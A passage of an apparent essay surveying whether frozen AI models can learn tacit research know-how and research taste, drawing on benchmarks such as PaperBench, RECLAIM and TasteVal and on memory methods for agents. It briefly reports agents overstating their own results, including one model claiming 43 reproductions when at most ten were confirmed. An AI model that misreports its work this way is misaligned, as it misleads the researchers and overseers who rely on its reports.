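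The collective part of this tacit knowledge is a sense that researchers share of how large an improvement must be before they care about it, which tests are still respected, and which comparisons a sceptical reader will demand. Nobody decides these standards, and they change from year to year.

### What training can put into a model

A model can get tacit knowledge from its general training on public text or from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Here, that dataset is a laboratory's own code, logs and messages.

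| Know-how | Kind | From public text | From a laboratory's own records | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a loss curve | Closest to somatic | Partly, from guides and discussions of common shapes | Well, from thousands of past runs whose outcome is known | Patterns that appear only at a new scale or with a new method |
| Choosing what to check when a run diverges | Somatic and relational | Largely, from guides and published logbooks | Well, including faults of the laboratory's own machines | Hunches and fixes that nobody logged |
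| Knowing which published results fail | Mostly relational | Only where someone published the failure | The laboratory's own failed attempts | Rivals' failed attempts, and papers newer than the training data |
| Knowing one laboratory's code and past failures | Relational | Hardly at all | Whatever reached the code, logs and messages | Unwritten reasons, and everything since the last training |
| Judging what the field will accept | Collective | Well, up to the date of the text | A little | Later changes of standard |

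The table is a judgement about what the data contain, and no experiment has tested each cell. It suggests that the know-how people find hardest to explain may be easy for a model to learn. For example, nobody can fully describe how to read a loss curve, but a large laboratory has records of many thousands of runs and how each one ended, which make a good set of practice problems with answers. By contrast, a model cannot learn from training why a team dropped an idea if nobody wrote the reason down, even if it takes only one sentence to explain.

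Fine-tuning helps most with private results. Engram, a start-up that wants to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, is betting on this. But a laboratory's records mostly cover what people thought worth recording, and the laser builders did not think their transformer was. Fine-tuning also only captures knowledge up to a certain date. If a project changes direction every fortnight and the laboratory updates its model every few months, the model will soon be out of date, so it has to get the latest facts from its context.

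Inexpensive labour from AI agents can turn some unrecorded knowledge into records. In 2026 a public challenge set AI agents to reproduce about 2,200 papers from the machine-learning conference ICML. A trustworthy list of which papers held up would give newcomers, human or model, knowledge that used to spread by word of mouth. The organisers rechecked every case in which an agent claimed to have refuted a paper, because agents' reports of their own results can be unreliable. In *RECLAIM*, a model called MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successful reproductions, but an independent grader confirmed at most ten.

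### Rebuilding a result from the paper

A model that has the craft should be able to rebuild a result from its published description, which the laser builders could not do. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving agents 20 papers from ICML 2024 and asking them to write all the code from scratch and run the experiments. Agents could browse the internet but could not look at the papers' original code. The researchers then ran each agent's program on a fresh machine, so that an agent could not pass off numbers it had typed in as results.

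To grade the work, the benchmark's designers and the papers' authors broke each paper into a tree of requirements, with 8,316 at the lowest level across all the papers. A grader model marks each lowest-level requirement as met or not met. The score of any branch is the weighted average of the parts below it, *s* = Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is the weight the designers gave part *i* for its importance and *sᵢ* is its score. If a branch has two requirements, with weights 3 and 1, an agent that meets only the first gets 75%. Agents therefore earn credit for correct code even when the final numbers are wrong.

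Because the papers alone were not enough even for this test, its designers added a sheet of clarifications from the original authors to each one, which served roughly the same purpose as the telephone call in Collins's study. With that help, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. On three of the papers, people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each paper, compared with 26.6% for o1.

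The model was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still taking in the paper, and overtook it after about 24 hours. One would expect this pattern if people learn a project as they go and a frozen model does not. But most of the models also had a simpler fault, which was that they often stopped early and announced that they were done. A harness that removed the option to stop and prompted the agent to work piece by piece raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4% on the full set. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now far behind the best.

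Later tests vary how much the agent has to rebuild. *NatureBench* (2026) lists several. In AutoExperiment, the agent must restore functions deleted from working code. In FIRE-Bench, it gets only a broad question and must rediscover a paper's finding. In NatureBench, it tries to match or beat a published result by any method. CORE-Bench is among the easiest, since the agent only has to rerun code that already works, and recent models score near the maximum.

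*RECLAIM*, published in September 2026, comes closest to the question Collins studied, because it sorts papers by what their authors released. Salunkhe and colleagues chose one central result from each of 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. They gave an agent the paper, whatever its authors had made public, and a generous budget of chip time. The agent succeeds if it gets the published number, within a tolerance, from an experiment it ran itself. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, traces the number back to the run that produced it.

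| What the authors released | What the agent must do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run it | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

Without the code, the best agent reproduced about one result in seven. Raff, also working without the original code, reproduced almost two in three of the papers he attempted. The comparison is rough because he worked on different papers, set his own standard of success and had no time limit. Still, it suggests that a machine-learning paper often contains enough information for an expert who already has the practical skills, which was not true of the articles on the TEA laser.

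Missing tacit knowledge may explain some of the agents' failures. Only 20 of the 100 papers gave enough detail for the researchers to take the cost of the experiment directly from the text. In seven, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper. Of the 73 successful runs, 58 used the authors' own program, where such details are already settled. In 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but its result fell outside the tolerance. The cause could be an unstated detail, an error or chance, and nobody repeated the experiments by hand to find out.

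The most common mistake, though, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write out the method and never check any part of it against the numbers in the paper. The successful agents that rebuilt a method checked it before they spent chip time, a habit found in every training guide. On average the failed runs used 29% of their budget, so most of these agents still stopped early, as o1 had. These look like failures to use public knowledge, and better frozen models may well fix them. The two stronger agents made the checking mistake less often than the two weaker ones, but they were no less likely to test the wrong released file.

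Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and ran each of their four models only once per paper. Their figures therefore show how well cheaper models performed in 2026, and the strongest models could do much better.

### An expert hire and a frozen model

Suppose the team that is testing stricter filters for its training text is eight months into the project, and hires an expert from a rival laboratory. She has the craft. She can read a loss curve, write the filter and spot a badly designed comparison. But she does not know four things that the team knows:

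- The best result of the third month was false, because test questions had leaked into the training text. Someone explained this in a chat message at the time.
- Two identical runs can differ by 0.4 points on the team's main test, so a smaller gain means nothing. Everyone has a feel for this and nobody has measured it.
- The team dropped one filter because it was slow, although it worked. The log says only "dropped".
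- One group of machines occasionally gives wrong numbers. A single engineer knows which.

She writes useful code within a week or two, since that takes mostly craft. Within a month she has run the standard comparison often enough to have her own feel for the noise. She learns about the leak when she brings up the third-month result in a meeting and a colleague corrects her. Nobody had told her because nobody remembered that a newcomer wouldn't know. She hears about the slow filter and the bad machines the same way, when her work happens to involve them, so she needs several rounds of experiments to learn most of these facts. A reasonable guess is that the team would let her choose the next experiment alone after three to six months. Amodei's figure for a new engineer learning a codebase was six months.

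A frozen model might be more useful than a new engineer on the first day. It can read the whole codebase and the logs in a few hours, and search the team's chat messages if its harness allows it. If it has enough chips, it can run the standard comparison eight times to measure the noise, which is better than relying on the team's intuition. But it can't find out why the team dropped a filter or which machines are unreliable if nobody wrote these things down. It could ask an engineer on the team, but like the new engineer, it would have to know what to ask.

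A newly hired researcher remembers each correction from a colleague, and by her third month she has collected dozens that she never asked for. A frozen model keeps the same corrections only if the harness saves them or the laboratory trains on them. The researcher also brought a sense of what tends to work at large scale, which the model could not have had. Her contract forbids her to pass on her old employer's secrets, but this sense came with her, much as know-how about lasers spread between laboratories when people moved.

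The model's disadvantage may shrink as agents do more of the work. A person who abandons a filter may leave only one word in a log, but when an agent does it, the harness can keep everything the agent wrote along the way, probably including the reason. A laboratory with 30,000 agents would soon have the most complete research records ever kept. The difficulty would then be recognizing which details matter, as it was for the visitors to the laser laboratories, who could see the whole apparatus but couldn't tell that the transformer was important.

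## Research taste and how it has been measured

A newcomer can bring research taste to a project without knowing its history. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides research taste into strategic taste, which is choosing what to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to do it, including designing and interpreting experiments. The team with the text filters uses strategic taste when it decides that stricter filtering is worth a month of its time. It uses tactical taste when it chooses to train eight small models instead of one large one, and when someone asks whether the one that did better did so by chance.

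The sceptic's first premise is that researchers develop research taste over months. Anthropic agrees that people are still better at choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognizing when an approach is a dead end. It also suggests that taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

### Taste as a multiplier on computing power

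Suppose two researchers work on the same problem with one chip each. One tries every setting she can think of and gets a good result after 40 hours of chip time. The other works out beforehand that half of those runs cannot help, skips them and gets the same result after 20 hours. For the laboratory, his judgement is worth as much as a chip twice as fast. By the definition in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of this skill in AI models, he has twice her experimental taste.

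Better research taste would ease the shortage of computing power that Davidson worries about, so some forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend heavily on how fast models' taste improves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who makes one of these forecasts, supported the design of TasteVal.

A multiplier of two means that a researcher gets the same result in half the time on the same hardware. It does not mean that they would get it in the same time on half the hardware, because Jaffe and Sherburn gave each researcher a single chip and allowed one experiment at a time. A researcher who runs ten experiments in a row on one chip can learn from each before starting the next, while one who runs all ten at once on ten chips learns from the results only once.

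### How TasteVal works

Jaffe and Sherburn built eight research tasks from scratch and keep them secret so that solutions don't end up in a model's training data. The tasks include selecting training text, training a language model, fine-tuning one, predicting human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts.

They did publish one task that they had left out of the test. The researcher has to choose 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's loss on clean text, with each language weighted equally. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. A natural first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The researcher then has to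 decide what to test next, and every test uses chip time. Repeating the Zulu text so often may do more harm than good, much of the pool is menus, cookie notices and spam, and the order of the documents may also matter.

To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and never writes or sees the code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements and runs each experiment and reports the numbers without interpreting them. One monitoring model rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the Coder, and another rejects reports that contain advice or reveal the final score. The Researcher can check its progress on a validation set, but its grade comes from a test set it never sees. It therefore gains nothing by picking a method that looks better only on the validation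 set, which partly addresses Reed's worry about sealed laboratories.

Each run has 40 hours of chip time on one H100, an Nvidia chip designed for AI, and must end within 120 hours of starting. Time the Researcher spends thinking while the chip is idle does not count towards the 40 hours.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts worked with the same Coder and budgets, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. This is a demanding standard, because a model's score is the average of its six attempts.

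The compute multiplier is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed to reach it. Two runs seldom end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the worse of the two final scores. If the expert ends at 1.0 after 40 hours of chip time, and the model passes 1.0 after 20 hours and goes on to 1.5, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If a weaker model ends at 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert had passed 0.6 after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

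Measuring models far weaker than the experts takes an extra step, because an expert's first submission may already beat anything such a model produces. Jaffe and Sherburn compare these models with GPT-4, then convert the result into expert units using models that fall between GPT-4 and the experts. They use Opus 5.0 in the same way for models stronger than the experts.

They also calculate a performance multiplier, which ignores chip time and compares the final scores. On this scale a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1, so the model that reached 1.5 in the example has a multiplier of 1.5.

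### What the models scored

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table gives some of them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
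| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Among the models in the standard harness, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above the experts. It cost an average of $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for a person, counting salary and chip time. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure.

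Until December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out, the best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0. But the performance multiplier, which is based on final scores, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

Both trends can be right, because the last improvements on a task usually take the most chip time. Suppose an expert reaches 0.9 after 10 hours and needs another 30 to reach 1.0. A model that ends at 0.9 has a compute multiplier of 0.25, and a model that ends at 1.0 has a multiplier of 1, so a result 11% better gives a multiplier four times as high. The faster trend is the relevant one for estimating how far a fixed stock of chips will go, as long as progress on the laboratory's own problems slows in the same way. It doesn't mean that models' results become twice as good every three months, and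 it covers less than a year of releases.

### Reasons for caution

Jaffe and Sherburn had another model, Fable 5.0, search the literature and classify 540 submissions that the Researchers had marked as final answers. It could label a submission as tuned (a known recipe with adjusted settings), composed (known parts in a new combination), modified (a known part with a structural change) or invented (at least one part that does not exist in the literature). It found no invented submissions, and none among about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs.

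The human experts did not invent anything either. Of their final submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or these problems may not need it. Either way, the result shows that a model can beat good researchers at the kind of work that, according to Favaro and Clark, makes up most of AI research. It is not evidence about whether a model can produce the rare ideas that change a field.

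Models were also worse than people at telling a real improvement from chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea partway through. A frozen model could measure the noise in the filter team's results on its first day, but judging by Fable 5.1's runs, it often wouldn't.

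In real research there is often no reliable score to aim at. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made a version in which the Researcher had no validation data and did not know how they would score its work. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. In almost every run the models made their own test. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. The experts did not attempt this version. They would probably have done worse without a score too, so the models' standing relative to people may have changed less than the figures suggest.

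The tasks also use a single chip, far below the scale at which laboratories train their best models, and scoring a submission usually takes less than ten minutes. The compute multiplier leaves out the chips that the Researcher itself runs on, so a laboratory's real gain would be smaller. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on.

The scores may also understate what the models can do. Jaffe and Sherburn spent little effort on improving the harness, and a better Coder might raise the scores. They also checked whether the split between Researcher and Coder held models back. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.84 it got as Researcher alone.

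### Predicting results before running the experiment

A researcher who can foresee the outcome of an experiment does not have to run it. To measure this skill, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from 120 of the runs. They gave each model the task, a description of the experiment and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run, and asked it to predict the experiment's score.

Jaffe and Sherburn divided each prediction's error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run. If scores had typically moved by 0.02 and the prediction was wrong by 0.01, the error is 0.5. Always predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. Some error is unavoidable because identical experiments give slightly different results. By rerunning 24 experiments nine times each, they estimated that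 even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211.

Models have closed about half the gap between an error of 0.608 and one of 0.211. The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend holds, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. This decline is much slower than the recent growth of the compute multiplier, which suggests that most of that growth came from something other than better foresight. One possible source is persistence. 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their solution after 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often stuck with their first working solution and adjusted its settings.

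### What TasteVal shows about frozen models

The Researcher is a frozen model, so during a run it learns about a task only from the results, articles and notes in its context. Jaffe and Sherburn limit the context to 200,000 tokens. When the context fills up, the harness uses the model provider's compaction method or deletes the oldest messages. In early trials, models that could read a million tokens did no better without the limit.

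The median model run took 48 hours of wall-clock time, and people worked for a median of 67 hours. If the experts had been learning about a project in a way that the frozen model could not, the model's advantage should have shrunk as the run went on. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the multipliers as if every run had stopped earlier, and Opus 5.5's multiplier was between 2.0 and 2.4 for every cut-off from 10 to 40 hours of chip time. The experts' scores varied widely, and there was no clear sign that a larger chip budget would have let them overtake the models. In PaperBench, by contrast, people overtook o1 after about a day.

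The result counts against part of the sceptic's first premise. For problems of this size, a model can get enough taste from training, without months on the job, to design experiments better than an expert who has worked in the field for years.

TasteVal does not test the part of the premise about project knowledge, because the experts were new to the projects as well. It compares a frozen model with a well-prepared new hire in her first two weeks, not with someone who has spent eight months on the project. To make the second comparison, a test would have to run for months, or give both sides the records of a long project and have people who worked on it compete against the model.

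The experiments also show that a frozen model's taste can vary with how much it thinks. With the same weights, Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 when set to think briefly, 0.97 at medium effort and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then tried a harness that kept the model from sitting idle during an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens of thought. It began to write down numerical predictions before seeing the results, list in advance the conditions under which it would stop an experiment, and read more widely. On the six tasks used for this comparison, it was 1.38 times as efficient as at maximum effort and cost 53% more, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain. More thinking may therefore make up for some of the experience that a frozen model cannot accumulate, but it requires more chips.

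### Measuring the choice of problems

A laboratory can find out in 40 hours whether one way of choosing training text beats another, but it may take years to learn whether the question was worth asking. People who want to test a model's choice of problems have therefore used substitute measures of a problem's value, most often citations.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from 2.1 million, matching each pair by field and date. They trained models to pick the more-cited paper in each pair from the titles and abstracts, rewarding only correct answers. In testing, they showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion weights from 69.7% to 82.7%. On papers from 2025, later than any in the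 training pairs, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. GPT-5.4, with no special training, scored 81.6% overall and beat the trained model on computer science papers, 87.5% to 83.5%.

Judging what a field will value draws on what Collins would call collective knowledge, and these results suggest that a model can learn much of it from public records. This may not be true of every field. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports that leading models performed close to chance when judging social-science research, and placed too much of it in the middle and favourable categories. Its proposed remedy is also to train models on the historical record, in this case on which work a field published and how prestigious the venues were.

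*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict what happens in research after a cut-off date, using only records up to that date and no internet access. For example, models might pick which of four new papers will gain the most citations, guess whether a paper will win an award, or say what a professor will work on next. Giving the agents more steps to examine the records generally helped, but whether tools helped at all depended strongly on the task.

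These tests measure judgment of papers that already exist. By the time a paper has an abstract, someone has chosen the problem, made the method work and decided that the result was worth publishing. A researcher deciding what to work on next has none of that information. Citation counts also favor fashionable subjects and can miss work whose importance emerges late, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

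They also trained a model to propose ideas. It read a paper and suggested several follow-up projects, and their citation model compared every pair of suggestions. Each idea's reward was the share of the others it beat. The trained model's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, but the judges were three other language models, and nobody carried out any of the ideas.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) gives reason to doubt such judges. Jiang had a model write 200 research ideas, half after reading papers from before June 2023 and half from only the name of a topic, then searched 27,589 papers from the next 30 months for close matches. An idea scored highly if a matching paper had many citations or had appeared at a leading conference, and scored zero if nothing matched. The ideas written after reading papers averaged 0.297, and the others 0.119. A language model that judged the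 same ideas rated the two groups almost the same, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of ten. Among the ideas written after reading papers, those the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower on later impact, with a correlation of −0.29. The judge gave 8.0 to one proposal for a game-theoretic framework that was too vague to match any paper.

In Jiang's test, the model that wrote the ideas had training data up to December 2023, so it may already have read papers from the first six months of the period the test treated as the future. This flaw affects both halves of the experiment and does not obviously explain the gap between them, but it makes the scores less reliable. The method also penalises an idea that nobody else had, since no later paper will match it. Jiang accepts this bias towards conformity, but it is a serious problem for measuring research taste, because the choices that speed up a field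 most may be those that others would not have made.

Research taste can also be measured against the judgment of experienced people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, Anthropic, August 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced safety researchers. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals. The paper estimates that an experienced researcher would agree on 77%.

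Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, then kept only the judgements they felt strongly confident in. Together these steps raised the labels' agreement with other researchers from 53%, barely better than chance, to 68%. The models had no such discussion, so the comparison with people may be a little unfair to them. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) also found that scientists' ratings of an unchanged idea varied when they rated it again, although the weight they gave to criteria such as clarity and applicability remained stable.

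A test that scores models against people's answers cannot show that a model has better taste than those people, because it counts every disagreement as a mistake. TasteVal avoids this by basing its scores on the results of running the experiment. No one has yet built a test like this for choosing research problems, and the evidence that models choose problems badly is weaker than the evidence that they now design experiments well.

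### Would the model have taken a better next step?

Anthropic compared Claude models with its own researchers on real work. It looked at sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

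Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Both models faced the same moments, so their scores can be compared. The 64% is weak evidence that the model has better judgement than a researcher, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the researcher had chosen badly.

According to a footnote, on a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its suggestions more than half the time only in a project where more than two-thirds of the researcher's steps were poor. Nobody has published the real proportion, but it is unlikely to be that high at a leading laboratory.

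The figures have other limitations. The judge belongs to the same family as the models it judged and may favour suggestions that resemble its own. It also had to guess what would have happened if the researcher had followed the model's advice. The comparison also predates Opus 5.0 and later models, which did much better than their predecessors in TasteVal.

The researchers could also draw on the weeks before the session, conversations with colleagues, and experiments they had run elsewhere, while the model had only the session. Some of the strong moves that the models failed to match may have come from this knowledge rather than better taste. Anthropic's comparison cannot separate the two. To do so, Anthropic would have to give the model a good record of those earlier weeks and see whether its 20% went up.

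## Notes, logs, retrieval and long context as project memory

A harness can give a frozen model a record of earlier work without changing its weights. It can keep the whole history in the context, replace the older part with a summary, save notes and logs in files, search those files as needed, or have many agents write to a shared record. How well these methods can replace a researcher's memory of a project depends on how much material the project produces and how well the model uses the part it reads.

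### Ninety days of reports

Suppose the team with the text filters runs 100 experiments a day, and agents write a 5,000-token report on each one, giving the settings, the scores and an interpretation. That makes 500,000 tokens a day and 45 million in ninety days. Several of the models in TasteVal can read a million tokens at a time, so the reports would fill their context in two days. A context ten times as long would be full in twenty days.

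Most of the record therefore has to be shortened or stay outside the context. Fitting all 9,000 reports into a million tokens would leave about 110 tokens for each and no room for the agent to work. A more sensible harness might keep an index with one 40-token line per experiment. This would take up 360,000 tokens and leave space for about a hundred full reports, with some room to spare. An agent reading the index could see that the team had tried a certain filter and what it scored, but 40 tokens would seldom be enough to explain why somebody doubted the score.

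A long context also takes a lot of computation and memory. In the standard design, a language model compares each new token with every token before it. The software saves intermediate results for the earlier text so the network doesn't have to reprocess it, but the network still has to consult all of those results. Reading *N* tokens takes about *N*²/2 comparisons in each layer of the network. One context with a day's 500,000 tokens needs about 125 billion, while a hundred separate contexts with one 5,000-token report each need 1.25 billion in total. The saved results also occupy memory on the chip, which limits how many agents can share the chip. Some newer designs skip many of the comparisons, but they may miss relevant passages as a result.

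A model may also fail to use a fact that is in its context. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that performance can depend strongly on where in the input the relevant information appears. That may be one reason the models in TasteVal did no better with a million tokens than with 200,000.

### Summaries, files and search

Compaction, which replaces older text with a summary, can lose some detail each time. Suppose each compaction turns 200,000 tokens into 20,000. The agent then has room for 36 more reports before the next compaction, and compacts 250 times in ninety days. If each summary kept a particular detail with a probability of 99%, a detail from the first day would have about an 8% chance of lasting to the end. In practice, the probability varies by detail. A model will probably carry the best score so far through all 250 compactions, but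 it is more likely to lose something that looked unimportant at the time, such as the reason the team dropped a filter.

The way the harness shortens the context affects results even when the weights are the same. *Context Language Models* (2026) compared several methods on one model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The strongest existing method on the coding tasks was the kind of summary that OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses. The paper's new method matched it on one benchmark while using 70% as much computation to re-read old context. On another, the new method scored 73.7%, compared with 67.0% for the summaries.

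Files avoid this repeated summarising, because a log entry doesn't change until someone edits it, and it takes up no context until an agent opens it. A harness can save every command and result automatically, and an agent can record its reasons for each code change. A good log could hold everything the new hire on the filter team didn't know: the leak, the noise of 0.4 points, the slow filter and the unreliable machines. But the agent has to open the right file, and the entry has to still be true. If the team changes its main test, the 0.4 figure will probably be wrong, and the file won't show that.

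With 9,000 reports, an agent has to search. It can look for keywords. In another common method, software splits the files into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that is similar for passages about similar things. When the agent asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question too, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and copies them into the context. Search uses little context, since ten full reports take up 50,000 tokens, about a thousandth of the record.

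Search fails when the question doesn't resemble the answer. An agent that looks up the best result of the third month will find the report that announced it, but may miss a chat message about leaked test questions unless the message names the same experiment.

Retrieval can also return advice that hurts performance. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent with fixed weights repaired code in several families of tasks and stored instructions for itself, keeping those that passed tests. When all tasks shared one store, an instruction from one family could hurt the agent's work on the others. Restricting retrieval to instructions from the same family raised its average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further sequences of tasks, the agent with restricted retrieval scored 0.063 higher than the agent with the shared store and 0.055 higher than an agent that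 never updated its memory, so using the shared store was slightly worse than storing nothing new.

### The same agent with and without its past

The idea of improving a frozen model through text is several years old. *CLIN* (2023) described an agent that kept notes as it worked through simple science tasks in a simulated world. Notes from earlier tasks raised its score on the first attempt at new tasks by 13 points, and updating the notes raised the score by another 7. Research problems are harder, and it was unclear whether the same approach would work on them.

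The most direct test is in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is a loop in which an agent edits a training script, checks the result, and keeps or discards the change. Such loops usually start afresh for each problem. Qin and colleagues ran each agent twice on a series of related problems, once keeping its conversation, code, notes and results throughout, and once starting every problem with a new session and an empty workspace. The model, data and time limit were the same in both runs.

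They tested Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 in Codex, and Kimi K3 in a harness called OpenCode. The problems came in nine families of three to five each:

- Three families used synthetic data. Their five classification problems shared one table of 150 features, but each problem had a different rule for the right answer.
- One asked for the equation behind some noisy measurements. Most of the equations became simple after a similar change of variables, but one broke the pattern, to see whether the agent would check.
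- Three asked for forecasts, of energy systems, road traffic and readings from electricity transformers.
- Two used tables of real data from public benchmarks and competitions.

An agent had 30 minutes per problem. It could submit any number of solutions but had to choose one as final, and it never saw the scores on the hidden test data. On the first problem in a series, an agent has no earlier work to draw on, so Qin and colleagues based their comparison on the other 32.

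They scored the final solution on a scale from 0 to 100 and also measured how efficiently the agent searched. For each moment they took *r*(*t*), the best hidden score so far, counting it as zero before the first valid submission, and averaged it over the time limit *B*:

*U* = (1/*B*) ∫₀ᴮ *r*(*t*) d*t*

Suppose two runs both end at 80 points without improving on their first solutions. If one submits its solution after 6 minutes and the other after 15, *U* is 64 for the first and 40 for the second. The first run leads by 24 points in search efficiency, although the final results are identical.

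| Agent | Minutes to first valid solution, with and without its past | Gain in search efficiency | Same gain, timed from the first valid solution | Gain in final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.5 / 18.7 | +21.3 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 / 16.3 | +20.9 | +6.6 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | 7.7 / 11.1 | +7.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 / 8.5 | +6.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4 / 9.2 | +3.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

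All five agents searched more efficiently with access to their past work, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions. On average, their lead in best score so far over agents that started afresh shrank from 24.0 points after a quarter of the time to 15.7 after half, 6.5 after three-quarters and 1.2 at the end.

Almost all of the early lead came from having a working program sooner. When Qin and colleagues measured the gain starting from each run's first valid solution, it nearly disappeared for every agent except Sonnet. When they also subtracted the score of that first solution, the gain was slightly negative for all five agents. So past experience gave the agents a quicker start, and gave Sonnet a better first solution, but it didn't make any of them better at improving a solution.

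Sonnet's gains also varied widely across task families. It gained 41.2 points on the equations and 18.5 on the energy forecasts, but an average of 1.2 on the other seven families. Without a past, it scored the lowest of the five models, 70.3 compared with 79.9 for Opus 5, so it had the most room to improve. The stronger models may already have learned in training most of what a weaker one has to find out by trying.

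Each result comes from a single pair of runs, except for GPT-5.6 Sol, where Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times. Sol's gains in search efficiency varied by up to 7.1 points, which is more than the gain for two of the agents and nearly as much as the gain for Opus 5. The agreement between all five agents is therefore better evidence than any one of those three gains.

### Insight cards and anchoring

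An agent that continues in the same session keeps its code, conversation and habits. To test written lessons alone, Qin and colleagues started a new session for each energy forecasting problem and passed on only "insight cards", which an agent had written about its earlier experiments. Each card gives a claim, the evidence for it, the agent's confidence in it, where it applies, what to do about it and when it would fail. Some sessions received cards from earlier problems in the same series, some received cards from an unrelated series, and some received none.

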